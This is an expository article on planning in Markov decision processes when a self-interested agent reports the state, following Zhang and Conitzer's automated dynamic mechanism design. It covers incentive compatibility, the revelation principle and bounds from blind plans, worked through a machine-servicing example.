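# Planning in a Markov decision process when the state must be reported by a self-interested agent

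## The planning problem and its parts

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. At every step the world is in one of several states. A decision-maker picks an action and receives a value that depends on the state and the action. The world then moves, partly at random, to its next state. The model goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s and is now used in operations research, control engineering, finance and artificial intelligence. Its standard form assumes that the decision-maker always knows the current state.

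In many organizations that assumption fails because the person who decides does not know the state, but someone else does. A machine's operator knows more about its condition than the plant manager does, and researchers know more about their progress than the company's board. The decision-maker has to ask someone who may prefer a different decision. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives this situation a general form, as planning in a Markov decision process in which a self-interested agent reports the state. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies which rules to set when other people hold private information and will use it to their own advantage. "Dynamic" means that the rules run over many periods. "Automated" means that an algorithm computes them from a description of the specific case, whereas economists more often derive them by hand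 for a whole class of cases.

The planner, called the principal in much of the literature, chooses the actions. The agent sees the state and reports it, truthfully or not.

### When the planner sees the state

An episodic Markov decision process stops after a known number of steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts: a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a horizon of $T$ steps, the probability $P_t(s,a,s')$ of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ at step $t$, and the immediate value $v_t(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. The probabilities and values may differ from one step to the next. The planner wants to maximize the expected sum of the immediate values over the $T$ steps.

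Backward induction finds it. Write $V_t(s)$ for the most that the planner can expect from step $t$ to the end, starting in state $s$. Nothing remains after the last step, so $V_{T+1}(s)=0$, and for earlier steps

$$V_t(s)=\max_{a}\Big[v_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

At step $T$ the planner takes the action with the highest immediate value. This gives $V_T$ for every state, from which the planner computes $V_{T-1}$, and so on back to the first step. The maximizing actions at each step form an optimal policy.

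This policy needs no randomness, because, as Chen and colleagues state, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every state and at every step. It is also memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the time and the current state, because the right-hand side of the equation does not include the path that led to $s$. Time matters because a planner with one step left has no later rewards to consider. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, remark that choices on the last step generally look very different from choices made with many steps left.

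The computation is fast. Its work grows as $T\cdot|S|^2\cdot|A|$, because each step requires one sum over next states for every pair of state and action. But if the problem's description gives the horizon only as a binary number, the work can be far larger than the description, because a horizon of a million takes twenty digits to write and a million steps to work through. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, proved that finding an optimal policy is complete for exponential time in this case, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. This result does not affect Zhang and Conitzer's setting, where the input lists the values and transitions of every step separately and so grows with the horizon.

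Suppose a machine is good or worn, with probability 1/2 each, and a planner has two periods in which to run or service it. Running the machine leaves its condition unchanged, and servicing it makes it good for the next period.

| Action | Planner's value in period 1 | Planner's value in period 2 | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a good machine | 3 | 3 | good |
| Run a worn machine | 0 | 0 | worn |
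| Service, in either condition | 1 | 2 | good |

In period 2, a good machine yields 3 if the planner runs it and 2 if the planner services it, so $V_2(\text{good})=3$. A worn machine yields 0 if run and 2 if serviced, so $V_2(\text{worn})=2$.

In period 1 the planner adds these figures to the immediate values. With a good machine, running gives $3+3=6$ and servicing gives $1+3=4$. With a worn machine, running gives $0+2=2$ and servicing gives $1+3=4$. The best policy in both periods is to run the machine when it is good and service it when it is worn. This policy is worth 6 if the machine starts good, 4 if it starts worn, and $\tfrac12\cdot 6+\tfrac12\cdot 4=5$ before the planner knows the starting state.

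### When the planner has only a noisy reading

Suppose the planner cannot inspect the machine and relies on a gauge. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by adding to the ordinary process a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation for each action and resulting state. In their example, a robot moves through an office building, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to it.

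Since the planner can no longer choose actions based on the state itself, it can instead keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, which means that if it is computed correctly, further details of earlier actions and observations would add no information about the current state. Planning with a noisy signal is therefore also planning in a Markov decision process, with beliefs in place of states.

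Suppose the planner's only evidence is the gauge, which reads correctly four times in five, independently in each period. A first reading of "worn" raises the probability that the machine is worn from 1/2 to 4/5, and the planner's best plan is to service it now and run it next period, for a total of 4. A first reading of "good" lowers the probability to 1/5. The planner then runs the machine, and in period 2 runs it again if the gauge still reads "good" but services it if the gauge reads "worn", for an expected total of 4.96. The average is 4.48, so the gauge's errors reduce the planner's expected total by 0.52 compared with seeing the machine's state. The best response to a reading now also depends on the past. After a "worn" reading in period 2, the planner should service the machine if it was run in period 1, but should ignore the reading if it was serviced then, because a freshly serviced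 machine is certainly good.

Partial observation also makes planning computationally much harder. Backward induction solves the fully observed problem in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient algorithm is even less likely than for NP-complete problems. The problem is NP-complete when there are no observations and the planner can only fix a sequence of actions in advance.

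Even a poor gauge has an error rate that stays the same when the plan changes, so the planner can look up that rate and plan around it. A person who reports the machine's condition has no such fixed rate.

### When the report comes from someone with a stake in the plan

The point is easiest to see when the reporter is a pure opponent. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) study a decision-maker whose every observation comes from an adversary. The adversary knows the true state, chooses each observation from a set of permitted distortions, and tries to minimize the decision-maker's total reward. The paper notes that a partially observable process cannot represent this because it requires fixed observation probabilities, and here they depend on the adversary's policy. A sensible adversary bases that policy on how the decision-maker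 responds to each observation.

The interests of Zhang and Conitzer's agent may coincide with the planner's, conflict with them, or have little to do with them. Their motivating example is a company that sets up an internal research group to develop technology for a product due in five years. Progress is hard to monitor, so the company relies on the group's annual reports to manage it. In each report, the group states whether progress was satisfactory and whether it needs nobody, an intern or a full-time employee. The company then sets the group's pay and headcount for the year.

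A natural rule would raise pay after satisfactory progress, lower it after unsatisfactory progress, and allow hiring only when progress is unsatisfactory. If the group's members care mainly about their total pay, they will report satisfactory progress every year, whatever the truth. The company pays more and the product suffers. The company could add a large bonus that depends on the product's success. Overstating progress would then reduce the group's chance of the bonus, because a group that reports satisfactory progress cannot hire. But a group that is doing well may report that it is doing badly, because extra staff raise its chance of the bonus and the company pays for them.

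The company could also use other rules. It might allow only an intern at first, then offer a permanent job if reported progress improves the year after. It might allow interns unconditionally and never permanent staff, or cut pay for a while whenever somebody joins. Each rule makes some sense, but nobody can tell by inspection which combination is best, what numbers it should use, or whether a quite different kind of rule would work better than all of them, which is why Zhang and Conitzer want an algorithm.

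The model keeps the states, actions, horizon and transition probabilities of the episodic process, with $P_0$ for the distribution of the first state. It replaces the single value function with two valuations. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ is worth $v^P_t(s,a)$ to the planner and $v^A_t(s,a)$ to the agent, and the two valuations need not be related. The planner commits to a rule before the process starts, and each step then runs as follows.

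1. The agent sees the current state $s$.
2. The agent reports a state, which may or may not be $s$.
3. The planner's rule turns the report, together with the record of earlier reports and actions, into a probability distribution over actions, and the planner draws an action $a$ from it.
4. The planner receives $v^P_t(s,a)$, the agent receives $v^A_t(s,a)$, and the next state occurs with probability $P_t(s,a,s')$.

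The planner's reward, the agent's reward and the next state all depend on the true state and the planner's action. A false report can affect them only by changing that action.

A history $h=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t)$ is a sequence of states and actions, and $|h|$ is its length in steps. A mechanism is the planner's complete rule, which specifies the probability $\pi(h,s,a)$ of taking action $a$ for each history $h$ of up to $T-1$ steps and each current report $s$. (A mechanism may also attach a payment to each report, but the formulas below leave payments out.) The rule has no other inputs, so the planner cannot react to the value it has just received. That value would often reveal the state. For example, a planner who saw a run of the machine bring in 0 would know that the machine was worn. The model therefore fits cases in which results become known late, such as the success of a product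 after five years of research. A bonus for that success has to enter through the agent's valuation, as an action whose value to the group depends on how far the work has actually progressed.

Onward utility is what a party expects to collect from the present step to the end. If the agent reports truthfully, the planner's onward utility under mechanism $M$ is

$$u_P^M(h,s)=\sum_a \pi(h,s,a)\Big[v^P_{|h|+1}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_{|h|+1}(s,a,s')\,u_P^M\big(h+(s,a),s'\big)\Big],$$

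with the value zero once all $T$ steps are over. This is the recursion of backward induction with two changes. The mechanism's probabilities stand where the maximum stood, and the whole history stands where the current state stood. The agent's onward utility $u_A^M$ has the same form with $v^A$ in place of $v^P$. Averaging over the first state gives the overall utilities $u_P^M(\emptyset)$ and $u_A^M(\emptyset)$, where $\emptyset$ is the empty history.

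An agent who considers lying chooses a reporting strategy $r$, which assigns to each true history and current state a state to report. The planner's record then shows a reported history $r(h)$, which may differ from $h$. The agent's onward utility becomes

$$u_A^{M,r}(h,s)=\sum_a \pi\big(r(h),r(h,s),a\big)\Big[v^A_{|h|+1}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_{|h|+1}(s,a,s')\,u_A^{M,r}\big(h+(s,a),s'\big)\Big].$$

Reports appear only inside $\pi$. The mechanism is incentive compatible if $u_A^M(\emptyset)\ge u_A^{M,r}(\emptyset)$ for every reporting strategy $r$, that is, if no way of lying gives the agent more total utility than telling the truth. The inequality is weak, so an indifferent agent counts as truthful.

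Zhang and Conitzer add in the conference version of their paper that the agent can misstate only the current state, because the planner remembers all earlier reports. Whatever the true state is, the agent can report any state, the planner cannot check the report, and lying carries no direct penalty. The agent is also far-sighted. It maximizes its total utility over all $T$ steps and will accept less now to get more later.

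Once the mechanism is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary planning problem. Its state is the true state plus the record so far, its actions are the reports it can make, and backward induction gives it a best reporting strategy. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, accordingly describe Zhang and Conitzer's model as a partially observable process for the planner and a fully observable one for the agent. The description holds for the planner only while the agent's reporting strategy stays fixed. If the planner knows that strategy, reports are signals with known probabilities, like readings from a gauge. But the agent chooses its strategy after learning the mechanism, so if the planner changes the mechanism to do better against the current reports, the agent will report differently.

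The difficulty arises when the agent has private information and its interests differ from the planner's. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) shows that an optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time in a setting where the agent's interests may differ but it has no private information. If planner and agent share a valuation, Zhang and Conitzer observe, the problem becomes ordinary episodic planning.

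### Why the planner commits in advance

Gan and colleagues call a commitment a binding agreement to act according to the announced strategy. The agent takes the strategy as given and responds as well as it can, an arrangement that game theorists know as a Stackelberg game. In the notation above, the planner solves

$$\max_{M,\,r}\;u_P^{M,r}(\emptyset)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r\in\arg\max_{r'}\,u_A^{M,r'}(\emptyset),$$

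where $u_P^{M,r}$ is the planner's utility when the agent follows $r$. One optimization sits inside another, and the planner gets the benefit of any ties. A standard result, the revelation principle, lets the planner confine the search to incentive-compatible mechanisms.

Commitment matters because a mechanism works largely through promises about later steps. Suppose the company gives the research group an intern now and promises to make the job permanent next year if reported progress improves. When the good report arrives, the company already has the information it wanted, and it may prefer to save the salary. A group that foresees this has no reason to let the offer influence its reports. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the company is bound by its promises, which is a demanding assumption for a company that redraws its budget every year. A long-term contract or a published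 formula comes closer to meeting it.

In the purely adversarial case, the planner gains nothing from commitment. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of the first state, the planner's best policies against a worst-case adversary are exactly those that occur in some Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. When the two sides' interests partly overlap, the planner's commitment can give the agent a reason to be truthful that it would otherwise lack. In dynamic Bayesian persuasion, which Zhang and Conitzer describe as a dual of their problem, the informed party instead commits to a disclosure policy and tries to influence the party that acts.

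### The machine and its operator

Now suppose the machine has no gauge, so only the operator knows its condition. The planner's values stay the same. The operator gets 1 for each service and 0 otherwise, in either period and whatever the machine's condition, so $v^A_t(s,\text{service})=1$ and $v^A_t(s,\text{run})=0$. There are no payments. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, analyze a closely related economics problem, in which private values follow a two-state Markov chain and the designer, who cannot use transfers, elicits them through future allocation decisions. In the machine example, the planner's actions also change the state.

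The example has one empty history and four one-step histories (good or worn, run or serviced), and either of two current reports can follow each. A mechanism without payments is therefore a list of ten probabilities of servicing, one for each combination of history and current report. Six of the ten combinations can arise under truthful reporting. The other four, such as a report of "worn" right after a report of "good" and a run, contradict the way the machine behaves, so they can occur only if at least one report is false. The mechanism must still specify an action for them, because what happens after such a report affects whether the operator would want to make it.

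The ordinary plan takes the policy that would be optimal if the planner saw the state and applies it to the reports as if they were true. Here, regardless of history, the planner services the machine after a report of "worn" and runs it after a report of "good". If the operator is truthful, the planner gets 6 from a good machine and 4 from a worn one, as before. The operator gets nothing from a good machine, which the planner runs twice, and 1 from a worn machine, which the planner services once and then runs. Before either party knows the machine's condition, the expected payoffs from truthful reporting are 5 for the planner and 1/2 for the operator.

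## When ordinary planning is enough

Those payoffs assume that the operator tells the truth, but an operator who gains from every service and nothing from a run has a reason to lie. The ordinary plan takes little computation, so a planner should check whether it works before trying a more elaborate one. It always works when the agent has the same valuation as the planner. In other cases, a short calculation shows whether it works.

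### Why an agent with the planner's valuation tells the truth

Suppose the planner and the agent share the valuation $v_t$ at each step $t$, and let $\sigma_t(s)$ be the action that the ordinary plan assigns to a report of $s$. Then the agent cannot gain by lying to a planner who follows $\sigma_t$, and no other mechanism gives the planner more value. This result is Zhang and Conitzer's equivalence with ordinary planning.

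Under any reporting strategy $r$, the agent in true state $s$ after true history $h$ reports $r(h,s)$, and the planner responds with the action $\rho(h,s)=\sigma_t(r(h,s))$, where $t=|h|+1$ is the current step. Since $\rho$ depends only on the true history and state, a planner who could see the state could also follow it. A lie affects values and transitions only through the action, so the agent's total from lying equals what the policy $\rho$ would earn in the fully observed process. Truthful reporting produces the optimal policy, and no policy earns more, so the agent cannot gain by lying.

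Backward induction makes the last step precise. Write $M$ for the ordinary plan and $V_t(s)$ for the optimal value from step $t$ onward. The claim is that $u_A^{M,r}(h,s)\le V_t(s)$ for every history and state. It holds after the last step, where both sides are zero. If it holds at step $t+1$, then with $a=\rho(h,s)$

$$u_A^{M,r}(h,s)=v_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s,a,s')\,u_A^{M,r}\big(h+(s,a),s'\big)\le v_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_t(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\le V_t(s).$$

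The first inequality follows from the induction hypothesis, and the second holds because $V_t(s)$ is the maximum of that expression over all actions. Both are equalities when the agent reports truthfully. Averaging over the first state gives $u_A^{M,r}(\emptyset)\le u_A^M(\emptyset)$, which is incentive compatibility. The agent gains nothing by randomizing its reports, because its expected utility is then an average over deterministic reporting strategies.

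The same argument applies to the planner. Any mechanism, combined with any way of reporting, produces a possibly random policy for the observed process. So no mechanism can give the planner more value than the optimal policy, and the ordinary plan already achieves that value.

The inequality holds after every history, including one in which the agent has lied. The ordinary plan is memoryless, so past lies affect it only through the state they helped bring about. If a lie doesn't reduce the agent's total, it doesn't reduce the planner's either, because the two totals are equal.

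Economists use this argument for groups of agents. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2007) propose paying each agent the sum of the other agents' utilities in every period, so that each agent's objective is the group's total utility. Misreporting then only changes the decision plan, and the efficient plan already maximizes that total over all plans that use only the information available at each date. In *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2012) prove a similar theorem for a planner who coordinates several agents, each with a Markov decision process whose state the others cannot see. Their example is a taxi dispatcher whose drivers may misstate their locations to get more fares.

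In both papers, payments create the shared objective. Zhang and Conitzer's planner generally can't use payments this way, because the value of running a machine depends on its condition, which only the operator knows. Athey and Segal rule out such dependence by assuming private values, which means that nobody's payoff depends directly on what another party privately knows. Suppose the operator had no other interests and the planner paid it the planner's own value, calculated from the operator's reports. The operator would report "good" in both periods and collect 6, whatever the machine's condition. So in this model, the planner and the operator generally must already share a valuation.

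### What else the proof assumes

The planner and the agent must discount future steps at the same rate. If they do, one can multiply the discount into $v_t$ and the proof holds unchanged. Cavallo and colleagues therefore require a common discount factor. If only the agent discounts, its total no longer equals the planner's, and the two may disagree about when to accept a loss now for a gain later.

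They must also agree on the transition probabilities, since the proof uses the same $P_t$ to calculate the reward from lying and from the optimal policy.

Ordinary planning is enough only if payments don't depend on the report. Otherwise, the agent could save money by misreporting the state, even if the false report didn't change the action. A planner who also wants revenue would conflict with the agent over money, even if they fully agreed about actions.

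Finally, the agent must not want to leave. The theorem only covers the choice between ways of reporting inside the mechanism. An operator who shares the planner's valuation and starts with a worn machine can expect a total of 4, the most that anyone can get from that machine. If another employer offers 5, the operator does better by leaving.

### Different valuations that lead to the same choices

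The same proof applies if the agent's values are a positive multiple of the planner's plus a constant for each period, so that $v^A_t(s,a)=c\,v^P_t(s,a)+b_t$ with $c>0$. The agent's total is then always $c$ times the planner's total plus the sum of the constants $b_t$, so the two parties rank all policies identically. For example, this holds for an operator who receives a fixed wage plus 1 percent of the planner's value.

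A less obvious change also leaves the ranking alone. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, study potential shaping, an idea that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, and adds to each step's reward the potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Along any path the intermediate potentials cancel, so only those of the first and last states remain. With a finite horizon, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes, the potential at the end must be zero. Combining this with the changes above, and letting the potential vary with time, the agent may have any valuation of the form

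$$v^A_t(s,a)=c\,v^P_t(s,a)+b_t+\sum_{s'}P_t(s,a,s')\,\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s),\qquad c>0,\quad \Phi_{T+1}=0.$$

Its expected total is $c$ times the planner's, plus constants, minus the potential of the first state, which no report can affect.

For example, suppose the operator has the planner's valuation, plus 2 for ending period 1 with a good machine and minus 2 for starting period 2 with one. Running a good machine is now worth 5 in period 1 and 1 in period 2, instead of 3 in each. Servicing a worn machine in period 1 is worth 3 instead of 1. The best totals are still 6 starting from a good machine and 4 starting from a worn one, and the far-sighted operator still tells the truth.

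Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a converse for processes with a discount factor. Two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and a third change, which moves reward between possible next states without altering its expected amount. The third change does not arise here because the valuations do not depend on the next state. The key step is that if two parties rank every policy alike, one party's expected total is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant.

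Shared valuations are sufficient for the ordinary plan to work, but not necessary. The plan works whenever the agent cannot gain by lying. Consider an operator who gets 1 for running a good machine, 1 for servicing a worn one, and 0 otherwise. Under the ordinary plan, a truthful operator receives 1 in each period, the largest possible amount, so truth is optimal. Yet the operator ranks policies differently from the planner, who values "always run" and "always service" equally, at 3, while the operator expects 1 from the first and only 1/2 from the second. The ordinary plan also works with any agent if one action is best for the planner in every state, because the plan then ignores the reports.

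### How to test an ordinary plan

A planner who knows the agent's valuation can check directly, by solving the agent's own planning problem with the reports as its actions. The ordinary plan makes this problem small because it never consults the record, so the agent needs to keep track only of the time and the true state. Write $W_t(s)$ for the most that the agent can get from step $t$ onward, and $U_t(s)$ for what it gets by telling the truth:

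$$W_t(s)=\max_{\hat s}\Big[v^A_t(s,\sigma_t(\hat s))+\sum_{s'}P_t(s,\sigma_t(\hat s),s')\,W_{t+1}(s')\Big],$$

$$U_t(s)=v^A_t(s,\sigma_t(s))+\sum_{s'}P_t(s,\sigma_t(s),s')\,U_{t+1}(s'),$$

with both equal to zero after step $T$. Here $\hat s$ is the report. If $U_1(s)=W_1(s)$ for every state in which the process can start, truth is optimal. The planner can then stop, because the ordinary plan gives the full-observation value and no mechanism can exceed it.

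The test takes about as much computation as finding the plan did, because reports that trigger the same action can be treated as one. It depends on the agent seeing the whole state. In the more general model of Gan and colleagues, the agent, like the planner, may see only part of the state. Once the planner commits to a plan, the agent then faces a partially observable problem, which is much harder to solve.

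Zhang and Conitzer prove that the agent can gain by lying only if it can gain by misreporting once and telling the truth from then on. To find out whether it can, the planner needs to compute only $U$ and check whether one false report, followed by $U_{t+1}$, ever gives the agent more than the truth would. The full recursion also gives the agent's best lie and the amount the planner stands to lose from it.

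The machine's operator gets 1 per service, and the ordinary plan services the machine after a report of "worn" and runs it after "good". The table gives the operator's total from each report, assuming its later reports maximize that total.

| Period and true condition | Report "good" | Report "worn" |
|---|---|---|
| Period 2, good | 0 | 1 |
| Period 2, worn | 0 | 1 |
| Period 1, good | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
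| Period 1, worn | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The operator reports "worn" every time and gets two services, which raises its expected total from 1/2 to 2. The planner gets 1 in the first period and 2 in the second, whatever the machine's condition, for a total of 3 instead of the expected 5. The second "worn" report must be false, because a machine serviced in period 1 is good in period 2. The ordinary plan doesn't use this fact because its actions depend only on the time and the current report.

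Taking the operator's reports at face value gives 3, which is less than a planner could get with no information at all. Servicing first and then running, without asking the operator anything, gives $1+3=4$ from either starting condition. Planning with the unreliable gauge gave 4.48.

If several reports are equally good for the agent, the planner's loss may depend on which one the agent picks. If several actions are equally good for the planner, there is more than one ordinary plan, and another may pass the test when the first fails. A failed test therefore rules out a particular plan but does not prove that the full-observation value is unattainable.

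### A short-sighted agent with the planner's valuation

A myopic agent, which considers only its value in the current step, can spoil the ordinary plan even if it agrees with the planner about every action in every state.

In a modified version of the example, the planner and operator each get 3 from running a good machine, 1 from running a worn one, and 0 from servicing, in either period. The machine's condition changes as before. In period 2 the planner always runs the machine, for 3 or 1. In period 1 a good machine is worth $3+3=6$. With a worn one, running gives $1+1=2$ and servicing gives $0+3=3$, so the ordinary plan is to service it. Before the starting condition is known, the plan is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 6+\tfrac12\cdot 3=4.5$.

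Now suppose the machine is worn and the operator is myopic. Telling the truth leads to a service, which is worth 0 today, while reporting "good" leads to a run, which is worth 1. So the operator reports "good" and the machine stays worn. The total from a worn machine falls from 3 to 2, and the plan's value drops to 4. Over the two periods, the operator loses as much as the planner does.

The operator need not be fully myopic to lie. If it gives period 2 a weight of $\delta$ between 0 and 1, telling the truth is worth $3\delta$ to it and lying is worth $1+\delta$, so it lies whenever $\delta$ is below 1/2. Zhang and Conitzer point out that an agent may be a series of short-lived ones, as in a research group with high turnover where each member stays for a single period. Even if every member sincerely cared about the product, the reports would still be skewed toward this year's results. In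 Zhang and Conitzer's simulations with identical valuations, the ordinary plan also loses value when the agent is myopic.

Potential shaping changes nothing for a far-sighted agent, but it can make the myopic operator report truthfully. Suppose the operator's valuation adds the machine's remaining value at the end of period 1, 3 if good and 1 if worn, and subtracts the same amount at the start of period 2. Truthfully reporting a worn machine now gives the operator $0+3$ in period 1, while lying gives $1+1$, so it tells the truth. The later deduction gives it no reason to lie in period 2, because by then no report can change the amount.

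An agent with mistaken beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the operator is far-sighted but thinks that a service succeeds only with probability $q$, when in fact it always succeeds. The operator expects $3q+(1-q)=1+2q$ from telling the truth and 2 from lying, so it lies if $q$ is below 1/2. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies this kind of disagreement in a related setting, where the agent chooses actions using its own transition probabilities but the true ones determine the next state.

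### An agent with the opposite valuation

The opposite extreme is an agent who loses whatever the planner gains, so that $v^A_t(s,a)=-v^P_t(s,a)$. Adding a constant makes no difference, and Zhang and Conitzer use $1-v^P_t(s,a)$.

With the machine's original values, a far-sighted operator who opposes the planner can reduce the ordinary plan's expected value to 1.5. If the machine is good, the operator reports "worn" twice, and the planner gets $1+2=3$ from two needless services. If it is worn, the operator reports "good" twice, and the planner gets nothing.

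If the agent is far-sighted and its interests are exactly opposed to the planner's, no mechanism gives the planner more than the best blind plan, which is a sequence of actions that ignores all reports. This includes mechanisms that try to exploit the agent by doing the reverse of what its reports suggest.

The proof uses a strategy available to the agent under any mechanism, however much memory or randomness the mechanism uses. The agent ignores the true state and reports a simulated one. It draws an imaginary first state from $P_0$, independently of the real one, and reports it. After each action by the planner, it draws the next imaginary state from the transition probabilities for that action and the current imaginary state, and reports that.

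The planner's actions now depend only on the imaginary states, earlier actions and the mechanism's own randomness, none of which carries information from the real process. The actions therefore form a random sequence generated without feedback, and the planner's expected total is an average of the values of fixed action sequences. This average cannot exceed $B$, the value of the best fixed sequence, or blind plan.

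The simulation may not be the agent's best strategy, but that only strengthens the conclusion. Let $r$ be the simulation and let $M$ be any incentive-compatible mechanism. Because the two parties' totals add up to zero,

$$u_P^M(\emptyset)=-u_A^M(\emptyset)\le -u_A^{M,r}(\emptyset)=u_P^{M,r}(\emptyset)\le B.$$

The first inequality holds because reporting truthfully is at least as good for the agent as the simulation. If a mechanism is not incentive compatible, the agent's best response leaves the planner with no more than the simulation would, so the same bound applies. The planner can reach $B$ by using the blind plan, which ignores the reports, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

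The proof would also have worked if the agent reported the same state at every step. But under the simulation, the reports and resulting actions have the same probabilities as under an honest agent, so the planner cannot detect the simulation by checking whether the reports are plausible.

It matters here that the agent can report any state and is far-sighted. The adversary studied by Kaplowitz and colleagues must instead choose from a set of permitted distortions and may be unable to hide everything. A myopic agent with opposed values may deny the planner something now even if that helps the planner later.

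The machine has four blind plans.

| Blind plan | Planner's total, machine starts good | Planner's total, machine starts worn | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run, run | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Run, service | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Service, run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Service, service | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best plan is "service, then run", which is worth 4. The planner does not need to know the starting condition because the first service leaves the machine in good condition either way.

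### From full observation to none

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) places fully observable processes at one extreme and non-observable ones at the other. In a non-observable process, the decision-maker gets the same observation at every step, so it learns nothing and has to rely on a sequence of actions worked out beforehand. The process is fully observable to the planner if the agent shares its valuation and non-observable if the agent has the opposite valuation, although the machine and the available reports are the same in both cases.

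Computation becomes harder as we move from ordinary planning to blind planning. At each step, a blind planner has to use one action for all the states the process might be in, so it cannot choose state by state as backward induction does, and there are $|A|^T$ candidate plans. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within a constant factor of the best one, even for a blind planner. Zhang and Conitzer base their hardness proof on the zero-sum case.

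For any other agent, the value of the planner's best mechanism is at least $B$, since the planner can always ignore the reports, and at most the full-observation value. For the machine, these limits are 4 and 5, so the operator's knowledge can be worth at most 1 to the planner. The operator who gets 1 per service neither shares the planner's valuation nor opposes it. With this operator, the ordinary plan yields 3, which is less than the 4 the planner can get by ignoring the reports.

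## Computing an optimal mechanism over a short horizon

A planner who wants more than 4 from the machine has many rules to choose from. A rule can use the whole record of reports, and it can randomize. It can even allow for lies by discounting the reports of an operator who is expected to exaggerate. To evaluate each rule, the planner would have to work out how the operator would lie under it, but the revelation principle makes this unnecessary.

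### Why honest mechanisms are enough

According to the revelation principle, whatever a planner can achieve with a mechanism that the agent lies to, it can also achieve with an incentive compatible one. The idea is to let the planner do the lying. Let $M$ be any mechanism, with action probabilities $\pi$, and let $r$ be the agent's best reporting strategy against it. Define a new mechanism $M'$ by

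$$\pi'(h,s,a)=\pi\big(r(h),\,r(h,s),\,a\big).$$

Under $M'$ the planner takes the report as true, works out what the agent would have reported to $M$ in that situation, and acts as it would have under $M$ given that report.

If the agent tells the truth to $M'$, every action has the same probability as when the agent used $r$ against $M$, so neither party's utility changes. If the agent lies to $M'$ with a strategy $r'$, the planner applies $r$ to those lies. The agent then gets what it would have got from $M$ by applying $r'$ first and $r$ second. That combined strategy was already available against $M$, where $r$ was the best choice, so lying to $M'$ cannot beat telling the truth. The argument also works if $M$ uses messages other than states, such as answers to a questionnaire.

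Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, explain the proof by supposing that the agent tells everything to a personal mediator, which then deals with the planner as the agent instructs. The agent has no reason to lie to a mediator it controls. If the planner takes over the mediator and fixes its instructions, the agent has fewer ways to deviate than before, so honesty is still optimal.

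Applied to the machine's ordinary plan, the construction gives a mechanism that is truthful but poor for the planner. The operator's best response to the ordinary plan was to report "worn" twice, so under $M'$ the planner services the machine twice, whatever the operator reports. The operator now loses nothing by telling the truth, and the planner still gets 3. The principle helps with the search because the planner can maximize its own utility under truthful reporting, subject to the constraint that the agent can't gain by lying, instead of solving for the agent's best lies against each candidate mechanism.

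### Where the principle needs care

The proof assumes the agent can combine two lies into one. This can fail if the agent's ability to lie is limited. Suppose a machine can be good, fair or worn, and the operator can exaggerate the wear by at most one grade, because the planner would notice anything more. There is one period, and the operator wants the machine serviced. The planner wants to service the machine if it is fair or worn and run it if it is good.

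No truthful mechanism can service fair machines without also servicing good ones, because if a report of "fair" leads to a service, the operator of a good machine will report "fair". The planner can avoid this by servicing only after a report of "worn". The operator of a fair machine will then report "worn" and get a service, but the operator of a good machine cannot report "worn".

Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, exclude such cases with what they call the nested range condition. If an agent in one situation can pretend to be in another, it must also be able to send every message available in the other. Their version of the revelation principle holds under this condition.

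The same problem arises when lies are costly. Suppose a service is worth 1 to the operator, exaggerating wear by one grade costs 0.4, and exaggerating it by two costs 1.5. The planner can again choose to service the machine only after a report of "worn". The operator of a fair machine will then report "worn", because the service is worth more than the lie costs, but the operator of a good machine will not. The corresponding truthful mechanism would have to service the machine after a report of "fair", and the operator of a good machine would then make that report at a cost of 0.4. Zhang and Conitzer's model avoids both problems because lying is free and unrestricted, though they add that their techniques extend to the other settings.

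With several agents and several stages, whether the principle holds also depends on the type of equilibrium. Françoise Forges showed in 1986 that it holds for Nash equilibrium. In games with several stages, economists often require more than Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In a sequential equilibrium, players must also act sensibly after events that would never happen if everyone followed the equilibrium, and their beliefs about those events must be ones that small mistakes could explain.

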